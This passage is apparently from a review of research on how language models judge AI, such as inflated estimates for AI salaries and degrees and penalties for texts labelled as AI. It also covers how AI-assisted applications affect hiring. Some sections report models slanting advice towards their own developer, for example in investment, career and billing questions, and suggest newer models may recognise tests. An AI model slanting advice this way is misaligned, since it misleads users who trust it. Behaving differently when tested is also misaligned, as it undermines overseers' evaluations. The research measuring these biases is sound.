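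### Estimates for AI degrees

In the third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other qualifications a US college programme awarded in a given year between 2022 and 2024. Official records contain the same number, so the estimates could be compared with them directly. The prompt described the programme and the college, and gave the previous year's number if there was one. Trabelsi and colleagues compared 304 yearly records for AI programmes with 304 for other computing programmes at similar institutions.

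The ratio of estimated to true numbers was 28 per cent higher for AI programmes than for the others (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 46). General enthusiasm for technology cannot easily explain this, because the comparison programmes were all in computing, and a quarter of their records came from cybersecurity, which also has a reputation for growth.

However, 28 per cent can mean very few degrees. About a third of the records showed no awards at all. Because it is impossible to divide by zero, the researchers added one to both numbers and measured each error as

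(1 + estimate) / (1 + actual number).

Suppose a model estimates the number of awards correctly for ordinary programmes and shows the average excess for AI ones. For an AI programme that made 9 awards, it would estimate 1.28 × 10 − 1, or about 12. For one that made none, it would overestimate by less than one award.

New programmes account for part of the result. Among programmes with a record for the previous year, the excess was only 15 per cent and barely statistically significant. Newness alone does not explain the difference, because the researchers had matched programmes that lacked an earlier record with others that also lacked one. The models may have predicted that new AI programmes would produce graduates sooner than other new programmes.

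The excess also varied widely between models. It was 92 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 74 per cent for Mistral Medium 3.5, but only 12 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, which could be due to chance. Without the two models with the largest excess, the average was 19 per cent.

### Choosing between an expert and an algorithm

A manager might also ask a chatbot whether to give a task to a person or to software. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested how models make this choice in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. They adapted experiments on *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a person's.

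Eight models available in mid-2024 first rated how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. Every model rated the expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a scale from 1 to 100. The gap was wider when the prompt called the algorithm an "LLM agent".

The models saw ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and then had to bet $100 on one of the two. One had been right nine times and the other five. The expert had the better record in half of the trials, so a good bettor would choose the expert half the time. But when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend, the models chose the algorithm about 70 per cent of the time. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53 per cent of the time and the cardiologist 35 per cent,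 and made no choice in the rest.

Algorithms often predict better than experts, so a slight preference for them might be reasonable when the track records are close. It is much harder to justify betting on an algorithm that was right five times out of ten over an expert who was right nine times. The models' preference also seems to depend on the labels. When the researchers called both predictors algorithms, the models as a group showed no consistent preference for either.

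In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with larger and smaller versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. The table shows how often a model would choose the better predictor in a typical task, calculated from the researchers' regression results.

| Models | Expert has the better record | Algorithm has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
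| Smaller, 2026 rerun | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 rerun | 96% | Over 99% |

The newer models nearly always chose the better predictor. They still did so slightly more often when that predictor was the algorithm, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

Their trust ratings changed in the opposite direction. On average, they rated the expert and the algorithm almost equally, yet all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. This can happen if the algorithm is rated slightly higher on many tasks and the expert much higher on a few. The contrast found in 2024, when ratings favoured people but bets favoured algorithms, therefore no longer holds for these models.

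### Replacing staff and buying AI products

Bo and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks ChatGPT whether to lay off employees and use automated tools instead, but they did not test such a request. Trabelsi and colleagues did not ask whether a firm should buy an AI product. Both studies therefore offer only indirect evidence about this kind of advice.

A model could rate algorithms highly as predictors and still advise against layoffs, because layoffs also involve costs, employment law and the people who would lose their jobs. A model that overestimates AI salaries could even be more cautious, because a project that required hiring AI engineers would look more expensive than it is.

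A controlled test could repeatedly give a model the same business problem and a solution with the same price and record of success, described as an AI tool in some prompts and as ordinary software in others. If the model recommended the solution more often when it was called an AI tool, the label would be the cause. Advice to replace staff would be harder to test, because a person and a program differ in much more than their label.

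### Advice that involves the model's own developer

*DarkBench* (2025), a set of tests for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, uses the term "brand bias" for a chatbot steering people towards its developer's products. This differs from a pro-AI slant because the chatbot might recommend one AI company by disparaging another.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested for a similar bias in questions about investments and careers. In one test, a user was thinking of investing in a named AI company and asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. The answer should not depend on the company, but Claude models gave a lower probability when the user named Anthropic, their developer, than when the user named another company. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

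A model might have taken this as a question about the named company's own prospects, so the researchers ran another test in which the company appeared only as a tag in a tweet. The user asked how likely it was that any company would use language models to reach artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to language models when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

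In the subtler career test, a user had an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked for research papers on whether interesting work matters. The papers and summaries in Claude models' answers made a stronger case for moving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. For example, some researchers argue that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. Claude Fable 5 cited a well-known paper on this in 50 per cent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 per cent when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

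A single user could hardly notice this, because the paper is relevant in both cases. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55 per cent of its answers about offers from Anthropic. Most other models mentioned one in less than 1 per cent of their answers. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, partly because they developed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first.

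Some other developers' models show a similar bias when they discuss bad publicity. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured how much more favourably models treated their own developer, on a scale from −1 to 1. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear effect.

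Some of the prompts asked for practical advice. In one, a customer had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 advised them to keep the subscription. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable. At each of the four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest model was the least biased. This may be real progress, or the newest models may have been better at recognising that they were being tested.

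These two studies show that the developer's name can change a model's advice. Users did not ask which AI product to buy in either study, so the studies do not show how often a chatbot would recommend its own developer's product.

### Familiar stocks and brands

Models also favour some well-known companies for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, asked seven older models for investment advice in thousands of invented situations. They used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the recommendations were. The index is 0 if a model spreads the recommended money equally across products and close to 1 if it puts nearly all of it in a few. The average for stocks was 0.95, and the models repeatedly favoured Apple and Microsoft.

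Both companies sell AI products, but they are also among the largest and most discussed companies in the world. To show a pro-AI slant, a study would have to compare AI companies with equally large and famous companies in other industries. A high Gini index is not necessarily a fault, since a cautious adviser who nearly always recommended the same few index funds would also score highly.

In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models overwhelmingly chose familiar brands when products were otherwise identical, but this preference disappeared when the products differed in quality. The effect of AI job titles might also shrink if models had more information. The salary prompts didn't describe duties or skills, so the title provided much of the information about the job. A user who pasted in the full job advert might get a less inflated estimate, but the experiment did not test this.

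### Why models might overrate AI

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several causes of the slant but did not test them. The simplest is that models learn from text in which people often associate AI with growth and high pay. This would explain why an AI job title alone raised salary estimates, and why all 11 models showed the same slant, since developers train them on much of the same public writing.

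Later training could strengthen the association. In research on brands, *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) compared prompts that asked a model to recommend a brand with prompts that only asked it to name one. Asking for a recommendation shifted the odds towards certain brands even in base models, which had learnt only to predict text. The shift grew in all three model families tested when the models were trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Recommendations of AI might develop in the same way, but the study measured the odds of naming a brand, which can differ from the answers a model writes.

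That study also shows how one model can pass its tendencies to another. In half of the preference data for OLMo 3, the preferred answer came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from a much smaller model, and nobody judged which answer was better. If Qwen tends to recommend AI, OLMo may learn to do so too.

Another suggestion is that models overrate AI because developers train them to present themselves as AI assistants, but there is less evidence for this. The instructions in the three experiments did not describe the model as an AI, although it could have kept that identity from training. Bias towards its own developer does not seem necessary for a model to overrate AI either. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google in the tests by Betley and colleagues, while the related Gemini 3.5 Flash included AI in 82 per cent of its lists and overestimated AI salaries more than others. A better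 test would be to ask the same model the same questions with and without an instruction that it is an AI assistant.

Models may also favour ambitious options in general. *Growth first, care second?* (2026), cited by Trabelsi and colleagues, found that models' everyday advice tends to put exploration and growth ahead of kindness and connection. If people give higher ratings to advice that sounds ambitious, training on those ratings could produce this pattern, and models would then favour AI because it is known for growth. But the comparison with cybersecurity and other computing programmes suggests that this does not fully explain the preference for AI, at least in estimates of degrees.

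AI's real growth could explain much of its prominence in the lists. It explains less of the inflated estimates, because the researchers checked those against records. If a model were projecting the current boom onto earlier years, its estimates of AI degrees should be furthest off for 2022, the earliest year. The excess was 18 per cent for 2022, 8 per cent for 2023 and 54 per cent for 2024. These yearly figures are imprecise, but they don't support that explanation.

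Training text is the most plausible starting point, because it can explain both the lists and the estimates even if the model does not identify with AI. It is still unclear how much later training adds.

### Whether people follow the advice

Trabelsi and colleagues did not test whether their models' answers change what people do. Other research gives reasons to expect some influence. Finke and Casper cite experiments in which AI models persuaded people more effectively than human persuaders did, including experts with an incentive to win. But the models in those experiments were trying to persuade people, and a model listing five degree subjects is not.

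People may also discount what a chatbot recommends. Bo and colleagues cite research in which people avoided betting on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But people rarely see mistakes in career advice, because a student may not find out for years whether the advice was good. Investors may be easier to influence. Zhi and colleagues point out that many people who ask chatbots for investment advice have little financial knowledge, and cite research suggesting that such people are more likely to act on the advice.

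To measure directly how much this advice influences students, researchers could randomly give some a chatbot's usual list of subjects and others a list that omits AI, then compare which courses they apply for. This would not show whether the advice harmed anyone, since studying AI may be a good choice for many of them.

The harm from an inflated salary estimate is easier to identify. An AI engineer who relies on the estimate may ask for too much and lose the offer. But if the employer has consulted the same model, the engineer may get the higher salary at the employer's expense.

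## How people and models react to an AI label

In most of the experiments described so far, the judges did not know who had written each text. When people are told that a text came from AI, they usually rate it lower, and models often do the same. This drop in rating is called the *disclosure penalty*.

Researchers measure this penalty with a *label swap*, in which they show the same pair of texts with true labels, with the labels exchanged, or with no labels. If readers choose the AI text more often when it is labelled as human, the label must be the cause, because the text has not changed. Comparing only correctly labelled texts cannot measure the penalty, because the AI and human texts may also differ in quality.

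### People choose what they think a person wrote

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgements this way from online workers in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. The workers compared human texts with versions by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1 8B, and chose the more readable paragraph, the clearer news summary or the stronger argument. Without labels, they could barely tell which text was human, guessing correctly about half the time for paragraphs and arguments and 57 per cent of the time for summaries. The table shows how often they chose the AI text.

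| Task | No label | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| News summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Arguments | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

The study's summary reports a preference of "over 30%" for text labelled as human, which could be misread as percentage points. When the labels were correct, the share choosing the human paragraph rose by 16 percentage points, from 48.8 to 64.8 per cent, which is a relative increase of about a third.

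The workers may have feared that the AI texts contained invented facts, though the researchers noticed none in a sample they checked. The researchers suspect that people are reluctant to give up the idea that humans are more creative, but did not test this. The workers also earned only 42 to 60 cents for a few minutes' reading, so some may have relied on the label instead of reading carefully.

A lower rating after disclosure can be fair. A paragraph is just as readable whoever wrote it, but a cover letter is also evidence of the applicant's ability. An employer who learns that a chatbot wrote the letter has good reason to treat it as weaker evidence.

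### Trust in people who admit using AI

Disclosure can also affect how people see the author. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, report 13 experiments in which people placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's account (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Job applicants who admitted using AI for a cover letter were also trusted less.

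Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a person had reviewed its output. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and it fell further when someone else revealed the AI use.

Schilke and Reimann also pooled results from their own experiments. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. Because one team ran all the experiments, the pooled result is weaker confirmation than one from several teams would be.

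In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), the same researchers examined why disclosure reduces trust. Participants who learned that someone had used AI saw that person's way of working as less typical, the person as less committed to the job and the work as less authentic. The researchers' statistical model links the loss of trust to these three impressions.

### When the penalty shrinks or disappears

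Not every experiment finds a disclosure penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed each of 300 Americans one of two very short stories, both by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a human author's name, Claude's name or no name. They excluded 46 people, nearly all because they could not correctly recall who the author was supposed to be. On a scale from 1 to 7, the other 254 gave average ratings of 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study was too small to detect a modest penalty.

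The label did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. They typically estimated 148 minutes for the human author and 6 minutes for Claude. People who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more, even among those who knew it was Claude's. People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, while those with a high opinion showed no such difference.

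The penalty also depends on what the AI did. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that readers rated both essays and stories lower after learning that ChatGPT had helped generate the content. When ChatGPT had only edited the text, disclosure lowered the ratings of stories but not of essays. Readers' willingness to shortlist a piece followed a similar pattern. In news writing, the effect of a disclosure depends on how detailed it is, and *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) concludes that not every disclosure reduces readers' trust.

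Raters who seem to penalise AI may instead be lenient towards people. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as treating a tradition as proof. Each person saw either one kind of label on every comment or no labels. The table shows the average ratings of the fallacious comments on a scale from 1 to 5.

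| Label | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

People were much less critical when they thought a person was the main author. The AI label did not lower ratings below those of unlabelled comments, and sound comments received similar ratings under every label. In this experiment, disclosing AI assistance did not lower ratings if the label presented a person as the main author. Schilke and Reimann found a different result, perhaps because rating a stranger's comment is unlike deciding whether to rely on a colleague or an applicant.

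### Models react to the label too

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo* (first circulated as *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*), ran the same label swap on people and models. They used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write a version in each of the 30 styles. In the first experiment, 556 people and 13 models chose which of two passages better matched the style. In the second, 14 models wrote new versions and judged them against Queneau's. The table shows how often the judges chose the AI passage.

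| Judges | No label | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models (second experiment) | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The effect was about as large when the researchers replaced the first experiment's labels, which named GPT-4 and Queneau, with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when they credited "an award-winning AI" and an unnamed human. Queneau's fame therefore probably doesn't explain the effect.

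The models also changed their reasons to fit the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words under the correct label, but dismissed the same words as excessive when they were labelled as AI-written. In the second experiment, swapping the labels changed the model's choice in 32.5 per cent of 5,846 comparisons. One exercise banned the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Models chose this attempt 29 per cent of the time when it was labelled as AI-written and 64 per cent when it was labelled as human-written. People were less likely to choose it when it was labelled as human-written, though only about 30 people judged it in each condition.

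Haverals and Martin conclude that models amplify a human bias, because the labels affected the models 2.5 times as much as people. That ratio may apply only to this task and these participants. By the same calculation, swapping the labels moved the online workers in Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues' study by 32 to 37 points, about as much as it moved Haverals and Martin's 13 models.

Other models hardly reacted to labels. Nahar and colleagues gave their comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no reliable difference in ratings between any two labels. These models rated the logic of one comment at a time, while the models judging Queneau had to choose between two passages on a matter of taste. Even a slight preference can change which passage a model chooses, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

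Tests on newer models also find small effects on ratings. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in 90 AI-written texts from 0 to 10. He changed only the file name, to names such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_ChatGPT". All three models rated the texts lower when the file name included an AI's name, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average.

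The results were less consistent for four documents that Popov had written himself. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol rated them 0.09 points lower under an AI name than under his name or no name, and Gemini 4 Argon rated them 0.20 lower, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated them 0.12 higher. The effect of a name also varied widely between documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated one document 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, and another 0.56 points lower. The file name was part of the prompt, and a small trial suggested that uploading the file could change the effect.

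### "Your own" and "another model's"

A label can also name the model that produced the work. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf and colleagues (2025) found that the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text. False names shifted the judges' votes by up to 50 percentage points. These names carry reputations, so the result does not show whether a judge favours work simply because it is labelled as the judge's own.

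Chae and colleagues avoided that problem by leaving out the names. In their blind test of story ingredients, described earlier, self-preference disappeared on three of the four scoring criteria after the researchers' corrections. Judges scored their own selections slightly lower on the fourth, originality, but this result did not hold in a further check.

The researchers then paired each judge's own selections with others it had scored about equally. The judge scored every selection again under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 out of 7, and those labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six of them both raised scores under that label and lowered them under the other. Only the increase was reliable for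 Claude Opus 4.7, and only the decrease was reliable for GPT-5.5.

The labels also affected scores for research proposals, but by less. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10. It also raised the novelty score but lowered the feasibility score. Both labels described AI work, so this experiment did not test whether the judges would prefer work labelled as human.

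### How a model can favour AI prose and penalise the label

An AI-written text and its label can affect a model judge's verdict in opposite directions. In Haverals and Martin's second experiment, models chose AI passages slightly more than half the time when they were unlabelled, but only 40 per cent of the time when they were correctly labelled. Popov found that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol favoured their own unlabelled texts but gave lower ratings to texts with an AI's name. After he allowed for how well each model wrote and how generously it scored, Gemini gave its own unlabelled texts 0.55 extra points and GPT gave its own 0.34. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave lower ratings to texts with an AI's name, but it didn't favour its own texts, which it rated 0.28 points lower than expected.

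Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn the penalty from training text in which "AI-generated" often appears beside criticism. Training on human ratings may also teach models to defer to people. The researchers tested neither explanation. The models' stated reasons do not show which explanation is right, because the models wrote them after choosing.

These results also bear on whether judges favour AI text because they recognise it. If a judge recognised an unlabelled advert as AI-written and reacted as it does to an AI label, it should give the advert a lower score. Judges strongly prefer unlabelled AI adverts, which suggests that they either do not apply this penalty or favour the style enough to outweigh it. Recognition could still raise a score if the judge took the advert for its own work, since the "own" label raised scores in the experiment by Chae and colleagues.

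An AI label may not be enough to cancel a strong preference for AI prose. Models chose GPT-4's unlabelled adverts 89 per cent of the time in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues. If a label lowered that figure by 20 percentage points, the same drop as in the first experiment on Queneau's passages, models would still choose the adverts 69 per cent of the time. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the effect on adverts could be quite different.

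### The author's dilemma

If a model screens an author's work before a person judges it, the author may benefit from using AI but lose by disclosing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an applicant has a 20 per cent chance of passing a model's screening if she writes without AI and 30 per cent if she uses it. A recruiter then accepts 50 per cent of the applicants who pass, but only 40 per cent of those who disclose using AI.

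| What the applicant does | Passes the model | Recruiter accepts | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes without AI | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Uses AI and tells the recruiter | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Uses AI and says nothing | 30% | 50% | 15% |

In this example, the applicant does best by using AI without disclosing it. If the recruiter accepted fewer than a third of the applicants who disclosed using AI, those applicants would do worse than someone who had not used it.

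Silence carries the risk of exposure. If the recruiter accepts only 20 per cent of applicants whose AI use comes to light, and *q* is the chance of that happening, the silent applicant's overall chance is

0.30 × [0.50 × (1 − *q*) + 0.20 × *q*] = 0.15 − 0.09*q*.

This falls below the 12 per cent for disclosure only when *q* exceeds one in three. An applicant who thinks discovery is unlikely therefore has a reason to hide her use of AI, even though being discovered would leave her worse off than disclosing it.

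Disclosing within the application could also hurt her chances at the first stage, because the model would read the disclosure too. Popov found that a file name alone can change a rating. When journals or funders require disclosure, as some do, people who comply are judged more harshly, while those who conceal their AI use avoid this unless someone finds out. In their 2026 paper, Schilke and Reimann warn that this can encourage concealment and penalise those who disclose, even when their work is just as good.

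## Why people put their work through AI, and who cannot

An applicant need not like AI, or think that it writes well, to have a reason for using it. Suppose ten equally good people apply for a job, and a model picks four of them for interview. Five used AI to write their applications, and each of those five is 60 per cent more likely to pass than each of the others. That figure is the top of the range in the shortlisting simulation by Xu and colleagues, read as a comparison of chances. If *n* is the chance of passing without AI, then

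5 × *n* + 5 × 1.6 × *n* = 4,

so *n* is 4/13, or about 31 per cent, and the chance with AI is about 49 per cent. The table shows how these chances change with the number of people who use AI.

| Applicants using AI | Chance with AI | Chance without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 38% |
| 5 | 49% | 31% |
| 9 | 42% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | – |

The first person to switch to AI raises her chance from 40 to 60 per cent, and the last raises hers from 26 to 40. Everyone gains by switching, whatever the others do. But once all ten have switched, each has a 40 per cent chance, the same as when nobody used AI, and some are now paying for a subscription. Anyone who stopped while the others continued would see her chance fall to 26 per cent.

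AI cannot raise the applicants' average chance, because there are only four places. It could still make the applications clearer, which might help the employer choose people who suit the job better, and it might save the applicants time. The example assumes that the advantage stays at 60 per cent however many people use AI, but employers may stop rewarding good writing once everyone can produce it.

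### What applicants report

Many applicants seem to be following this incentive. HRO Today describes a survey by the company Clutch in which 84 per cent of applicants used AI to edit their résumés and 66 per cent used it to write cover letters. Eighty per cent had changed their writing style to get past AI screening. Yet 93 per cent worried that AI-written applications make it harder for qualified people to stand out.

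Other surveys give lower figures. Indeed's *The Artificial Applicant* (2026), a report on Australia, found that 41 per cent used AI to write applications. It also found that 52 per cent of job seekers wanted employers to disclose their use of AI in recruitment, while 37 per cent thought candidates should not have to disclose theirs. Fortune (2026) reports a LinkedIn survey of 19,113 people worldwide, in which a majority of applicants had used AI in their job search or planned to.

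Indeed and LinkedIn have a commercial interest here because both sell recruitment services. The answers also do not show that applicants expect models to prefer AI prose. An applicant who changes her style for a screening tool may just be copying keywords from the advert, which older software also rewards.

Applicants can use AI without trusting the screening systems that reward it. Fortune (2025) reports that only 8 per cent of 1,200 US job seekers polled by the hiring platform Greenhouse thought screening algorithms made hiring fairer. Recruiters have doubts too, and only 21 per cent of those surveyed were very confident that their systems were not rejecting qualified people, according to Axios (2026). But recruiters have a strong reason to keep using software, because they now process about 291 applications for each hire, up from about 100 in early 2021.

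### Does help with writing get people hired?

The largest experiment on this question predates ChatGPT. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) studied 480,948 people who joined an online job market in the summer of 2021. Their paper, *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, is an early version of the study by Wiles and colleagues mentioned earlier. Half of the newcomers, chosen at random, got software that underlined errors in their profiles and suggested corrections but did not write the text for them.

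The analysis covered the 194,700 people who completed a profile that the platform approved. About 3.1 per cent of those without help found work in their first month, compared with 3.3 per cent of those with help, a relative increase of 8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13).

The researchers considered two explanations. One, the "signalling view", is that good writing is a sign of ability, so software that improves anyone's writing makes weak workers look better than they are. The other, the "clarity view", is that good writing helps an employer see what a person can do. If the signalling view were right, employers should have been disappointed with the extra people they hired. But employers' private ratings averaged 8.84 out of 10 for workers who had received help and 8.835 for those who had not. This supports the clarity view, although the study could have missed a small drop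 in the quality of the extra hires.

The experiment could not show whether workers who got help took jobs from those who did not. Van Inwegen and colleagues expected this effect to be small, because the newcomers were also competing with established workers. If everyone had received the software, some or all of the 8 per cent gain might have disappeared, as in the example of the ten applicants.

*Labor Market Signals*, a later experiment by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, found that access to ChatGPT improved cover letters but did not lead to more interviews. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters to one of four large firms, and a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5. Recruiters from the firms, who did not know about the two groups, rated the letters written with access to ChatGPT more than 0.2 standard deviations higher.

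ChatGPT mostly improved the parts of students' job application letters that recruiters cared least about, such as introductions and conclusions. Students repeatedly asked it for help in explaining why they wanted the job, but those passages did not get better. It cut grammatical errors by 39 per cent but also introduced longer words, and recruiters found the letters no clearer overall. These recruiters were human, so a model judge that favours polished prose might still rate the letters higher.

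### When a good letter proves less

A tailored cover letter once showed that the applicant had read the advert and made an effort. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, an action can reveal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. If chatbots let everyone produce tailored letters with almost no effort, the letters should reveal less.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a proposal. They studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs between 2021 and 2024. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18 on how well it fitted the job.

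Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored than another raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. From late March 2024, a similar improvement was equivalent to a cut of only $14.85. Better-tailored proposals also used to predict which hired workers would finish the job with a five-star rating, but they later stopped doing so.

The change came from a weaker link between tailoring and effort. In the earlier period, applicants spent an average of 1.47 minutes reading the advert and writing a proposal, and a given worker tailored her proposals better when she spent longer on them. In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it averaged 11.88 points for tailoring, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among those written with the tool, proposals that took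 longer tended to score slightly lower.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they struggled to compete once price mattered more. The simulation removed the signal completely, whereas real employers still gave tailored proposals some weight in 2024. The researchers could not observe ability, so they inferred it from the workers' bids and the time they spent.

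Another possible weakness is that the language model may have overrated AI-written proposals, which would raise their scores without any improvement in fit and weaken the link between scores and hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, avoided this problem by measuring tailoring as the number of important words a letter shared with the job advert. They studied 5.8 million applications on the same platform in 2023 and found that the link between tailoring and callbacks (the employer contacting the applicant for a private conversation) fell by 52 per cent after the tool arrived.

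The tool also affected people who had not used it. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool and by 36 per cent for letters written without it. Some of those who did not use it may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers could not see who had used the platform's tool, so they apparently began to trust all tailored letters less. People without AI on Freelancer.com were overtaken by others, like those in the example of the ten applicants, and also got less credit for work they had done themselves.

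Workers with access to the tool became 5.2 per cent more likely to get a callback, but this result did not hold up under a check of the study's assumptions, so even the gain to individual applicants was uncertain. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages, as one would expect if applicants were competing for the same jobs.

The employers on Freelancer.com were people, and the platform did not use proposals to rank applicants. Within a month, these employers began to give less weight to tailored letters. A model judge might not adjust in the same way unless someone changed its instructions or replaced it. In the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, model judges that saw only a cover letter gave higher scores to letters resembling the job advert. An employer who relied on such a judge could keep rewarding tailored letters after they had stopped revealing much about the applicant.

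### Do applications become more alike?

AI narrows some differences between writers. Cui and colleagues found that access to an AI writing tool improved tailoring most for workers whose earlier cover letters had been generic. The improvement was about half as large for workers whose earlier letters were one standard deviation better than average. Abbas Nejad and colleagues also found that ChatGPT helped the weaker applicants most.

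Applications still differ in how well they are tailored. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the standard deviation of the tailoring scores rose from 2.96 before ChatGPT to 4.63 in 2024. One likely reason is that the later pool mixed highly tailored AI proposals with generic ones. Employers could still tell proposals apart, but they could learn less about the workers from the differences.

Both Freelancer.com studies compared each letter with a job advert. Letters that closely match the same advert probably share much of their wording, but neither study tested this directly by comparing the letters with one another. The Dutch results suggest that AI changes the standard passages most, and those were probably the least individual to begin with.

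AI also makes it easier to send more applications. The average job in Galdin and Silbert's sample attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and each application became less than half as likely to succeed. AI was probably not the only cause, because the number of workers applying grew by 46 per cent, while applications per worker grew by only 23 per cent.

### Removing an old penalty

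Growing similarity in writing may help people who write badly but work well. In the 2021 experiment, among workers who got no help, about 3 per cent of those who misspelled more than a tenth of their words found work in their first month, compared with 8 per cent of those who spelled about 99 per cent correctly. Software that corrects spelling could remove a disadvantage that has little to do with skill in coding or design. On this view, a model that favours polished text does no harm if everyone can get help polishing their writing.

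The software in that experiment reduced the disadvantage only slightly. It improved spelling mainly in the weakest third of profiles and made no difference to profiles in the middle or above. People who logged in from the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia spelled 2.4 percentage points more of their words correctly than people elsewhere, and the software narrowed this gap by only 0.2 points. It did not measurably narrow the gap in hiring. A chatbot might do more because it can rewrite a whole profile.

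These results are compatible with the loss of signalling on Freelancer.com, because correcting a sentence differs from inventing an interest in the job. Galdin and Silbert separated the two and found that, before ChatGPT, employers paid more for proposals that engaged with the particular job, but not clearly more for general qualities such as good English and a professional tone. Help with grammar may therefore reveal a worker's ability, while automatic tailoring hides how much effort she made.

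When employers learn less from letters, they also have to judge applicants by something else. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation on the platform grew 22 per cent stronger after the tool arrived. That change benefits workers with a long record of good reviews, while newcomers can no longer make up for having none as easily with a carefully written letter.

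### Who is left out

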